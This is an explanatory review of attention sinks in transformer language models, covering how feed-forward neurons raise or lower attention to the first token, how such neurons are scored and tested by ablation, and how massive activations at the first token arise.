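# Neurons that control attention to the first token in transformer language models

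## How attention to the first token works and where a neuron can change it

A transformer language model, such as GPT-2, Llama, Gemma or Qwen, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Many heads put most of their attention on the first position, whatever token is there, and a head that does this usually contributes little to the prediction. Some neurons raise or lower this attention to the first token. How they do so depends on what the neuron writes and what the head computes.

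### Tokens, neurons and heads

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. If a text has no BOS token, "first token" means whichever token comes first.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the vector at a token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for the Llama design as

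$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that arrives at block $i$, Norm rescales it to a standard length, and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Since blocks only ever add to it, what an early block writes stays in the stream for all later blocks, unless one of them writes the opposite.

A feed-forward block works on each token position separately and contains thousands of neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the plain form that GPT-2 uses. One neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

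$$\sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)\; w_{out}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual vector at the token. The dot product is large when $x$ points in the direction of the input weights $w_{in}$. The activation function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns clearly negative ones into roughly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" at a token when its activation there is well above zero. The output weights $w_{out}$ are a second fixed direction, and the activation sets how much of it is added to the residual stream.

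Llama and most newer models use a gated neuron instead, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, write for a whole layer at once. For a single neuron it comes to

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{up} \cdot x)\; w_{down}$$

SiLU has much the same shape as $\sigma$. The neuron now has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results, so it writes strongly only where both are large. The second factor can also be negative, so a gated neuron can write its output direction at one token and the opposite direction at another.

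Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. In the notation of Gurnee and colleagues, take a destination token $d$, which receives information, and a source token $s$, which supplies it. From the residual stream the head computes a query $q_d$ at the destination and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ at each source, each by multiplying the vector there with a matrix that training has fixed. The score of a source is the dot product $q_d \cdot k_s$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

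$$A_{ds} = \frac{\exp(q_d \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{t \le d} \exp(q_d \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_d = W_O \sum_{s \le d} A_{ds}\, v_s$$

The constant $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query. The sums run only up to $d$ because these models apply a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later tokens. "Attending to" a token means giving it a large weight $A_{ds}$.

### A head cannot attend to nothing

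Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. Suppose a head copies information from apostrophes, and the current token has no apostrophe before it. Every score may be low, but the softmax only compares scores with each other, so if they are all equally low, the head outputs the plain average of everything it can attend to. That average is added to the residual stream whether or not it is useful.

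A head can get round this by giving its weight to a token whose value is close to zero. For example, if the first of ten tokens has a scaled score of 5 and the other nine have a score of 0, the first token gets 94% of the attention. If its value is negligible, the head's output is about 6% of the average of the other nine values. If the first token's score falls from 5 to 2, its share drops to 45% and the output grows almost tenfold. A neuron can therefore strengthen or weaken a head's output by modestly changing this one score, without changing the proportions of attention among the other tokens.

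Vig (2019) noticed this pattern early, in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, using a tool he built to display every head of GPT-2 side by side. Many heads put all of their attention on the first token. He interpreted this as a "null" pattern that a head produces when the linguistic property it captures is absent from the text, and suggested that a model might benefit from a dedicated null position. (In his paper, "neurons" are single entries of the query and key vectors, not feed-forward neurons.) Other researchers described a similar "no-op" in BERT the same year.

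The current name, "attention sink", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). It refers to a token, usually at the start of the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Xiao and colleagues encountered the phenomenon when a method for processing very long texts failed. To use less memory and computation, the method stores the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens stored, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 stored, perplexity was 5.40. It was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced the first four tokens, so the meaning of those tokens hardly mattered.

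Sinks are very common in the models where researchers have looked for them. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in the Llama 3.1 family that give the BOS token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

### What the sink is for

The most direct explanation, which Vig already had in mind, is that attending to the first token lets a head do nothing. This requires the first token's value to be small, as it is in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues measured the vector each head would output if it attended only to the first token, BOS. In the median head of one GPT-2 medium model, this vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

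Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and BOS has the smallest, so the head changes almost nothing when it attends to BOS.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem about a small artificial task. Each sequence contains a BOS token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the mean of all tokens after BOS up to and including the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough error on this task must, with high probability, put nearly all of its attention on BOS at every position other than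 the trigger and BOS itself.

The proof is by contradiction. If the head put substantial attention on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it has to average those tokens, so its output there would be nearly zero too. Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. So the sum-to-one constraint is what causes the sink, at least for tasks of this kind. The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers, since it guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. It also doesn't prove that language modelling needs sinks. Sun and colleagues suppressed them almost entirely by adding a gate to the attention output, with little loss in prediction quality.

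A second account, from Barbero and colleagues, considers the whole model and argues that sinks slow over-mixing. Every attention layer blends some of each token's vector with those of other tokens, and with enough blending, all the vectors come to look alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to brushing dollops of paint together until only one colour remains. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token at the input can alter another token's vector at the output. The bound adds up all the routes from one token to the other through the layers, weighting each route by the attention along it. Attention to the first token leaves less attention for the other routes.

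Their evidence for this varies in strength. In Gemma 7B they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the disturbance spread much further through the model when they had removed the BOS token. But removing BOS can itself break a model. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in first place, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS in a similar way, the word-swap comparison partly measures the behavior of a broken model. The training experiments, which held the total amount of training text fixed and varied only the length of the passages, look more convincing. Models of about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks with passages of 128 tokens and strong ones with long passages, at comparable validation losses. The over-mixing account predicts this result, though it also seems compatible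 with the do-nothing account.

The do-nothing and over-mixing accounts are compatible, because a head that adds nothing at a token also mixes nothing into it. The do-nothing account describes what a single head does, and the over-mixing account describes what the model gains when many heads do it. Barbero and colleagues present the apostrophe head as part of their over-mixing argument, and Ran-Milo offers his proof as a complement to theirs. Sun and colleagues add that sinks also serve to bias certain heads towards short-range dependencies, which fits with a head whose output the sink can scale. The do-nothing account matters most for studying neurons, because it is the reason to expect that changing the attention to the first token changes how much a head contributes.

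### Why the first token and not some other

The causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues think this is why models learn to use the start of the text as an attention sink.

The first token can attend only to itself. A softmax over one item gives it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, the attention block at this position reduces to a fixed linear map of the token's own vector. Nothing from the rest of the text reaches it, so if the first token is always BOS, its residual vector at any given layer is the same in every text, and so are the key and value that each head computes from it. The model can use this constant as a reference point. The 2024 study *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys have unusually small norms.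 They attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, and in effect they act as a bias term.

In Llama-2-7B, being able to attend only to itself seems to be enough for a token to be treated as the first. Li and colleagues altered the mask so that the token at index 10 could not attend to anything before it, and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. That token became a new sink. This isolation is not enough in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) gave the first token the second position's vector. The first token still attended only to itself, but the average attention it received fell from 0.56 to 0.02.

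Training runs by Barbero and colleagues suggest how these results fit together. When BOS was not fixed at the start during training, 65% of heads still formed a sink at the first token (by a looser threshold of 0.3). When BOS had always come first, 91% of heads formed a sink with BOS in place and practically none did without it, even though the new first token was just as isolated. A model probably learns to rely on whatever marks the first position most reliably in its training data, which can be the BOS token itself if BOS always came first.

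### The two places where a neuron can act

A later token $d$ attends to the first token according to the score $q_d \cdot k_1$. The head computes the query $q_d$ at token $d$ and the key $k_1$ at the first token, and a neuron in an earlier layer can change either one.

When the neuron fires at the later token, it adds its output weights to the residual stream there, and the head's query matrix turns part of that addition into a change in $q_d$. If the change points along $k_1$, the attention score for the first token rises, the head attends more to that token, and its output at $d$ shrinks. Gurnee and colleagues call this an attention deactivation neuron, and they look for candidates using a score calculated from the neuron's output weights, the head's query matrix and the key of BOS. An attention activation neuron changes the query in the opposite direction, so the head attends less to the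 first token and contributes more. Either kind can respond to the content of the text, since the residual stream at $d$ carries information from everything up to that point, but it directly affects the query only at the token where it fires.

A neuron that fires at the first token, called a sink neuron, changes $k_1$, the key that every later token's query is compared with. Sink neurons write very large values, called massive activations, into a few dimensions of the residual stream. Because the stream is additive, these values persist and affect heads in many later layers. Li and colleagues study such neurons in Llama 2 and call them "super neurons".

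In GPT-2, a change in the first token's key can raise the attention it receives from every later token, because each query includes a bias that does not depend on the token. Ran-Milo and colleagues split the attention score into four terms. One of them, the product of the query bias and the key before its own bias is added, raises the first position's score by the same amount for every later token. When they set the query biases to zero, average attention to the first position dropped from 0.56 to 0.25.

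A sink neuron's activation cannot depend on the text that follows, because the first token receives no information from later tokens. In a model that always starts with BOS, the neuron fires in the same way every time. It can raise attention to the first token in general, but it cannot make a head inactive at one word and active at the next. That variation has to come from the later tokens, through their queries or through keys that compete with the first token's key. For example, a neuron that fires at a middle token can change that token's key and so draw attention away from the first token without changing $q_d$ or $k_1$. A head does not always need a neuron to switch it. The apostrophe head in Gemma is in the first layer, before any feed-forward block has run, so its switching cannot depend on a neuron.

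The two kinds of neuron also depend on each other. A deactivation neuron turns the query towards the first token's key, and sink neurons, in models that have them, largely determine that key. Even so, a paper on one kind may not mention the other, because deactivation neurons come out of research on what individual neurons do, and sink neurons out of research on why sinks and extreme activations exist. The two are easy to confuse, since both increase attention to the first token, but the position at which a neuron fires helps to tell them apart. A neuron that fires only at the first token cannot be a deactivation neuron, because the first token can attend only to itself, whatever its query.

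## Finding and testing neurons that switch a head off

A neuron at a later token can switch a head off only if the head outputs almost nothing when it attends to the first token. The neuron's output weights must also push the head's query towards the first token's key, and the neuron must fire strongly enough on real text to shift the head's attention. Gurnee and colleagues check these conditions in that order. They use the model's weights and the BOS vector for the first two, and intervene while the model runs to test the third.

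The paper's results come from GPT2-medium-a, one of five GPT-2 medium models that started training from different random weights. It has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons. Numbering starts at 0, so L4.3594 is a neuron in the fifth layer and L5.H0 is the first head of the sixth. These results don't show whether the other four models contain similar neurons.

### Checking that attention to BOS silences the head

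When a head gives BOS all of its attention, its output is the vector $W_O v_{BOS}$. The check compares the length of this vector with the average length of $W_O v_s$ for other tokens $s$, which gives the median ratio of 19.4 mentioned earlier. Because BOS has the same value in every text, the head's small remaining output carries no information about the text.

The check takes little compute, because running the model once on BOS alone gives $v_{BOS}$ and $k_{BOS}$ for every head. The version Gurnee and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024 reports the same results but adds the condition that BOS always comes first. If texts start with different tokens, each starting token has its own key and value and needs its own calculation. A single run is also not enough if the model has been modified to make the BOS vector carry information about the current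 prompt, as *BOS Summary* (2026) describes. In the Qwen vision-language models tested there, this modification makes the key and value of BOS vary with the prompt, and later tokens attend to BOS less.

Half of the heads have a ratio below the median of 19.4, and some may be far below it, so anyone who studies a single head should measure its ratio. Length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a short vector can matter if later blocks are sensitive to its direction. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used a more direct measure for BERT, an older model whose heads often attend to a separator token. It used gradients to estimate how much changing the attention to a token would change the model's output, and found that attending more or less to the separator made little difference.

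A third option is to remove whole heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head a sink score, the average attention that BOS receives from all tokens in the sequence, and finds that removing heads with high scores has minimal impact. This fits the idea that a head is idle when it attends to BOS, but a head with a high average can still be important at a few tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied three heads in GPT-2 small that give BOS more than 0.6 of their attention on average, and at least one of them has a large effect when the text repeats itself. A neuron that controls attention to BOS would be most useful for a head like this, because the head has an effect that the neuron could switch on or off.

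### Preparing the weights

A neuron writes to the residual stream, but a layer norm changes the stream before a head reads it. At each token, the layer norm subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. Multiplying a neuron's output weights directly by the head's query matrix would skip these steps.

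The learned numbers are easy to deal with, because multiplying and adding are linear steps and can be merged into the matrix that comes next. If $\gamma$ is the vector of multipliers and $\beta$ the vector of added numbers, the merged query matrix and bias are

$$W_Q' = W_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma), \qquad b_Q' = b_Q + W_Q\,\beta$$

Gurnee and colleagues write out the algebra for "folding in" the layer norm for the matrix that feeds the neurons. The same algebra applies to queries, keys and values.

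A second step, called centring, accounts for layer norm's subtraction of the mean. If a neuron adds the same number to every entry of the residual vector, the next layer norm removes it. That part of the output weights has no effect, so the procedure subtracts the mean from each neuron's output weights and from each row of the matrices that read from the residual stream. Without centring, a neuron and a head could appear to match because of a component that never reaches the head.

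The division by the standard deviation remains, because the standard deviation differs from token to token and no fixed matrix can absorb it. Llama and similar models use a norm that rescales the vector without subtracting its mean, so the constant component does reach the head, and centring would discard part of the head's input.

### Scoring every neuron against every head

With prepared weights, the score of neuron $n$ for a given head is

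$$h_n = \hat{w}_{out}^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, k_{BOS}$$

where $\hat{w}_{out}$ is the neuron's output weight vector scaled to length 1. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The key $k_{BOS}$ has 64 entries in GPT-2 medium. Multiplying it by $W_Q^{\top}$ turns it into a direction with 1,024 entries in the residual stream. Adding to the stream along this direction raises the head's score for BOS, and $h_n$ measures how far the neuron's output points that way. A positive score marks a candidate deactivation neuron and a negative score a candidate activation neuron.

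The calculation needs no text beyond BOS, so it can find neurons that rarely fire. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes a related search with the same advantage. That search used the weights and one sample text to look for first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the general character of a text, and it found some that were never active on the sample.

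To judge which scores are large, Gurnee and colleagues compare them with the scores of random directions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution and scaled to length 1. With $u = W_Q^{\top} k_{BOS}$, the scores of random directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $\lVert u \rVert/32$, where 32 is the square root of the number of dimensions, 1,024. A neuron whose output has a cosine of 0.3 with $u$ would therefore score almost ten standard deviations above the mean.

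The right cut-off also depends on the number of comparisons. GPT2-medium-a has about 18 million pairs in which the neuron is in an earlier layer than the head. If every neuron wrote in a random direction, roughly 24,000 pairs would still score above three standard deviations, so a cut-off of three would include many pairs by chance. Only about one pair would exceed 5.3. Dividing each score by $\lVert u \rVert$ also helps when comparing heads, because the formula normalises the neuron's weights but not the head's, so a head with a long $u$ gives every neuron a larger score.

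One weakness of the Gaussian baseline is that trained neurons don't write in random directions, and many may share a few directions for reasons unrelated to BOS. A neuron can beat this baseline even if it pushes the query equally towards the keys of all tokens. A stricter comparison would score the same neuron against the keys of ordinary tokens.

### What a change in one score does

A small example shows how much a neuron with a high score could affect a head's attention. Suppose the head can attend to three tokens, with scaled attention scores of 2 for BOS, 1 for A and 0 for B. The neuron then adds 3 to the attention score of BOS alone.

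| | BOS | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention before | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Score after | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention after | 97.6% | 1.79% | 0.66% |

The combined attention to tokens A and B falls from 33.5% to 2.4%. If the value vector of BOS is close to zero, the head's output shrinks by a factor of about 14 but keeps its direction, because token A still gets 2.7 times as much attention as token B.

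In general, if BOS starts with a share $p$ of the attention and the neuron adds $\delta$ to its score, the attention on all other tokens is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

A neuron's effect on a head depends heavily on how much attention the head already gives BOS. With $\delta = 3$, a head that starts with 95% of its attention on BOS loses 95% of its remaining output, whereas one that starts with 1% loses only 16%. In the example, an activation neuron that subtracts 3 from the BOS score multiplies the head's output by 2.7. No subtraction could more than triple it, because the other tokens already had a third of the attention.

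The value of BOS is also never exactly zero. At the median ratio of 19.4, the head's output shrinks by a factor of about 6 instead of 14, assuming for simplicity that the BOS vector is at right angles to the combined output of A and B and that this combined output has the typical length for a single token. Most of the remaining output comes from BOS. The information about A and B still falls by a factor of 14, so measuring output length can understate how completely the neuron has switched off the head.

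### Deleting the neuron's contribution to one head

The score describes what a neuron would do if it fired. Gurnee and colleagues use path ablation to find out what it does on real text. They run the model normally and record the head's attention to BOS and the length of its output vector at some token. Then they run it again with the neuron's contribution deleted from that one head's input at that token. Every other component that reads the residual stream still receives the contribution, so any change in the head comes from the neuron's direct effect on it.

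They repeat this on a random selection of tokens from the second half of the context. Near the start of a text, there are few other tokens to attend to, so BOS gets a large share of the attention whatever the neuron does. The second token, for instance, can attend only to BOS and itself.

The main example is L4.3594, the neuron in layer 4 with the highest score for head L5.H0. Where the neuron's activation is positive, deleting its contribution lowers the head's attention to BOS and makes the head's output vector longer, so the neuron normally raises attention to BOS and shortens the output, as expected from its score. The paper's text gives the direction of these effects but not their average size, so it is unclear whether the neuron nearly turns the head off or only weakens it slightly.

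The appendix adds five more pairs, which include both activation and deactivation neurons.

| Neuron | Head | Layer blocks between them |
|---|---|---|
| L4.3594 | L5.H0 | none |
| L14.411 | L15.H8 | none |
| L14.2335 | L15.H8 | none |
| L14.1625 | L15.H8 | none |
| L19.2509 | L20.H4 | none |
| L20.2114 | L22.H7 | both blocks of layer 21 |

Such neurons are not confined to the early layers, since five of the six are in the second half of the model. This may be related to where heads are idle. According to *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the average share of attention on BOS in GPT-2 rises after the early layers and then stays high. But six chosen examples are weak evidence of how these neurons are distributed over the model.

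L4.3594 had the highest score in its layer for its head, so the result shows that a high-scoring neuron can have the expected effect, but not how often high-scoring neurons fail to have it. Running the same ablation on neurons from the whole range of scores, including some near zero, would test how well the score predicts the effect. The head's shorter output is evidence that it does less, but Gurnee and colleagues don't measure whether the model's predictions change as a result.

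### What the score leaves out

Few published papers seem to use or criticize the score. The cautions here are inferences from the formulas unless a source is named.

The most basic one is that $h_n$ describes a direction, while the effect also depends on size. If the layer norm's divisor stays fixed, the neuron changes the scaled score of BOS by

$$\delta = \frac{a\,\lVert w_{out}\rVert\,h_n}{s_d\,\sqrt{d_h}}$$

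where $a$ is the neuron's activation at token $d$ and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the residual vector that the head reads there. A neuron with a high score that never fires has no effect. One with a middling score may matter more if it fires often and has long output weights. In GPT-2 medium $\sqrt{d_h}$ is 8, so adding 3 to the scaled score requires $a\,\lVert w_{out}\rVert\,h_n / s_d$ to reach 24. Multiplying each score by the neuron's typical activation and weight length would give a better ranking, at the price of running the model on some text.

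The sign of a neuron's score is also harder to interpret when the neuron is gated. In GPT-2, the activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron can have a strong effect in only one direction. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a neuron with a positive score could raise attention to BOS at one token and lower it at another.

**Other tokens' scores.** A neuron that changes the query changes its dot product with every key. If the neuron in the example had added 3 to all three scores, attention would not have changed. If it had added 3 to BOS and 2 to token A, BOS would have ended at 87.6% instead of 97.6%, and token A would have had 20 times the attention of token B, up from 2.7 times. The neuron would then have redirected the head as well as quietening it. Part of $h_n$ can also reflect a change that has no effect on attention. GPT-2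 adds the same bias vector to every key, so the product of that bias with the neuron's output raises all scores equally and cancels. Replacing $k_{BOS}$ in the formula with the difference between $k_{BOS}$ and the average key of other tokens would remove this bias term and account for most of the neuron's effect on other scores. The correction should matter most where BOS has an unusually short key, because the neuron may then change the other scores more than the BOS score.

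Deleting a neuron's contribution can shrink the residual vector. The layer norm then divides by a smaller number, so the rest of the query grows. For example, if BOS has an attention score of 2 and two other tokens have scores of 1 and 0, multiplying all three by 1.5 raises the attention on BOS from 66.5% to 78.6%, though nothing has pushed the query towards BOS in particular. A neuron with a score of zero can therefore alter attention to BOS if it writes a large enough vector. Gurnee and colleagues warn in the published version of their paper that treating layer norm as linear is sometimes invalid. Their example is the entropy neuron, which occurs in the last layers and makes the model's prediction less certain by enlarging the residual vector.

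Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the final layer norm's divisor. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average, once with the divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. The two results hardly differed for ordinary neurons, but for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, about 80% of the effect came through the divisor. The same comparison would work for path ablation. If attention to BOS changes only when the divisor is recomputed, the neuron acts through the vector's length and isn't steering the query.

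The effect of a given $\delta$ depends on the rest of the text, because it depends on $p$, and $p$ depends on all the other scores. Gibson measured the sum in the softmax's denominator across 1,000 texts for six first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely. The sum was fairly stable, but programming texts were outliers for two of the six heads. His argument for stability relies on heads attending broadly and depending only weakly on content, so the sum should vary more for a head that picks out particular tokens. So a neuron that switches off a head in news articles may have much less effect in computer code.

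In GPT-2, $k_{BOS}$ is the same for every later token. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The match between a neuron's output and the BOS key then varies with the distance between the current token and BOS, so $h_n$ has no single value, but it can be calculated at several distances. In Pythia-160M, only a quarter of each head's dimensions rotate, so part of the score doesn't depend on distance. In models that rotate all of them, a neuron might act as a deactivation neuron at one distance and have little effect, or the opposite effect, at another.

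GPT-2's query bias increases attention to the first token. The score rightly leaves out this effect because it doesn't depend on the neuron, but the effect does contribute to the starting share $p$.

### Choosing what to put in the neuron's place

Gurnee and colleagues' path ablation sets the neuron's contribution to zero. The common alternative, mean ablation, sets the activation to its average over many texts. If a neuron had an activation of 3 at every token, zero ablation would reveal a strong pull towards BOS, but mean ablation would reveal nothing because it would replace 3 with 3. Such a neuron contributes to the sink but never switches a head on or off, so mean ablation is the more relevant test for a claim about switching. For a neuron that is inactive at most tokens, the average is close to zero and the choice should matter less.

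At tokens where a neuron is inactive, mean ablation raises its activation to the average, which adds an effect that wasn't there. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this with a clipped version that lowers above-average activations to the average and leaves the rest unchanged.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, directly compared ablation methods on the entries of a head's output before the matrix $W_O$. They chose these over feed-forward neurons partly because most of the entries vary symmetrically around zero. They replaced a random half of the entries and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with averages and 51.3% with each entry's most common value. Values from unrelated random inputs lowered accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%.

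Zero and mean ablation gave similar results there, as expected for values centred on zero. Feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 take small negative values and occasional large positive ones, so the two methods could differ more for them, particularly for neurons that fire often. The large losses from random inputs are also a warning that an ablation can do harm simply by feeding the model values it never receives in normal use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that damages the model's predictions least, and report that this identifies the components behind factual recall better than earlier methods. For a single neuron and a single head, the practical approach is to run both zero and mean ablation and be suspicious if the results disagree.

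Removing one neuron at a time can give misleading results, whatever value replaces its activation. In the published version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues added a warning that several similar neurons may back each other up and others may consistently cancel each other out. Head L15.H8 is a possible case, since three of the listed neurons act on it. If all three push the same way at the same tokens, removing one may change little because the other two keep the head attending to BOS. If they push in opposite directions, removing any one could have a large effect even though their combined effect is small. Removing them one at a time and then together would distinguish these cases.

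Path ablation also covers only the direct path from the neuron to the head. In five of the six pairs, the head's attention block comes straight after the neuron's feed-forward block, so the direct path is the only way for the neuron to affect the head's query at that token. In the sixth pair, layer 21 lies between L20.2114 and L22.H7, and its heads and neurons can read the neuron's signal and write something that strengthens or reverses it. For all six pairs, the test leaves out the neuron's effects at earlier tokens, where it can change the keys and values that the head later reads. Capturing those effects would require removing the neuron everywhere and comparing the result with that of the path ablation.

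### Forcing a head onto BOS

Path ablation tests how a neuron influences a head. Stolfo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, tested what happens later in the model when a head attends only to BOS. They overwrote the attention pattern so that the head always gave all of its attention to the first token, instead of using a deactivation neuron.

Making a head attend to BOS is a gentler way of disabling it than the alternatives. Setting the head's output to zero would also remove the small constant vector that an idle head normally contributes. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) disables heads by spreading their attention evenly over all tokens, which stops a head from picking out particular words but makes it output an average over every token it can attend to. A head attends to BOS by itself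 much of the time, so later layers already receive the resulting output in normal operation.

The heads studied here are induction heads. When a passage repeats, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it, which helps the model continue the repetition. The three strongest in GPT-2 small are L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, counting from 0. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and recorded neuron 11.2378 in the final layer. This entropy neuron fires more strongly during repetition and keeps the model from becoming overconfident in its prediction.

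On the repeated half, the neuron's average activation is about 9. Forcing L5H1 to attend to BOS lowers it to about 4. Forcing L5H5 or L6H9 alone has no substantial effect, but forcing all three heads lowers the activation further, close to its level on the first, unrepeated half.

For comparison, they randomly chose six heads from the same two layers that also give BOS more than 0.6 of their attention on average but don't behave like induction heads. Forcing these onto BOS, alone or in groups of two or three, had little effect on the neuron's activation, which rules out the possibility that any change to attention in those layers would lower it. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though, because the induction heads presumably shift attention away from BOS during repetition, while many of the comparison heads may keep attending to it. Forcing a head onto BOS changes little if it already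 attends there. A stricter comparison would use heads that shift away from BOS just as much on the repeated half but perform some other task.

As a second control, Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output with its average over repeated text, and the neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. This average keeps the general signal that text is repeating but discards information about which token the head found. The drop to 4 therefore comes mainly from losing that general signal, as expected if attending to BOS turns the head off.

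The experiment also shows how a direct-path test can mislead. An induction head's direct contribution often appears to lower the activation of entropy neurons that fire more during repetition. Forcing the head to attend to BOS should then raise their activation, but it lowers it, probably because blocks between the head and the neurons read the head's output and write a signal of the opposite sign. The effect of silencing a head can also vary across tokens. When L5H1 is forced to attend to BOS, another entropy neuron, 11.2870, fires less on the first few repeated tokens and more on the rest.

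The two sets of experiments support both halves of the mechanism, but in different models and with different heads. In GPT-2 medium, a neuron moves a head's attention towards BOS, though the paper does not establish how far. In GPT-2 small, moving all of a head's attention to BOS has a large effect several layers later, but a natural deactivation neuron may never move the attention that far. One could test both halves together by finding a neuron with a high score for L5H1, deleting its contribution to that head at tokens where it fires, and checking whether 11.2378 becomes more active.

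## Finding the neurons that fire at the first token

The score for deactivation neurons treats the first token's key as fixed. Sink neurons help determine that key by writing massive activations, which researchers noticed before they found the neurons that write them.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the residual stream of Llama-2-7B after each layer. For a sentence of about ten tokens, the stream holds roughly 40,000 numbers after each layer. Their median magnitude in a middle layer is about 0.2, but up to four are far larger, and the largest is around 2,600. The researchers call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

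In Llama-2-7B, these values occur in only two of the 4,096 dimensions, 1415 and 2533. They appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They vary little with the text. Over 100 long passages, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83.

To test whether the model needs them, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the values once, in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their averages left it at 5.47, so the model depends on the values but not on their small variations. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm.

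Those experiments mostly left out the BOS token. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated them with BOS and on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Since removing massive activations barely affects perplexity in some models, finding the neuron that writes them does not show that the neuron is important.

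The most useful clue for finding the neurons is how suddenly the values appear. In Llama-2-7B, they are absent after the first layer, present after the second, and nearly constant from there until close to the end. A jump within one layer must come from that layer's attention or feed-forward block. In some other models, such as Phi-2, the values build up gradually over many layers, which leaves many more neurons to search.

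The attention sink appears immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues measured the norm (length) of the first token's vector as it enters each layer of Llama-2-7B, and the attention the token receives. Both jump at layer 2. Li and colleagues count layers from 0, as this report does from here on, so the vector entering layer 2 has just left layer 1, the model's second layer. (Sun, Chen and colleagues appear to count from 1 and call that second layer "layer 2".) The timing makes layer 1 the obvious place to look, but it does not prove that the massive activations cause the sink, because anything else layer 1 writes at the first token would arrive at the same time.

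### Ranking neurons by what they add at BOS

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues investigated why certain models eventually drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. They noticed that the repeated tokens receive about as much attention as the first token normally does, so they looked for the neurons that cause the attention sink.

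Their search starts with the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream at BOS. For a gated neuron $j$, this vector and its length are

$$c_j = a_j\,w_{down,j}, \qquad \lVert c_j\rVert = |a_j|\,\lVert w_{down,j}\rVert$$

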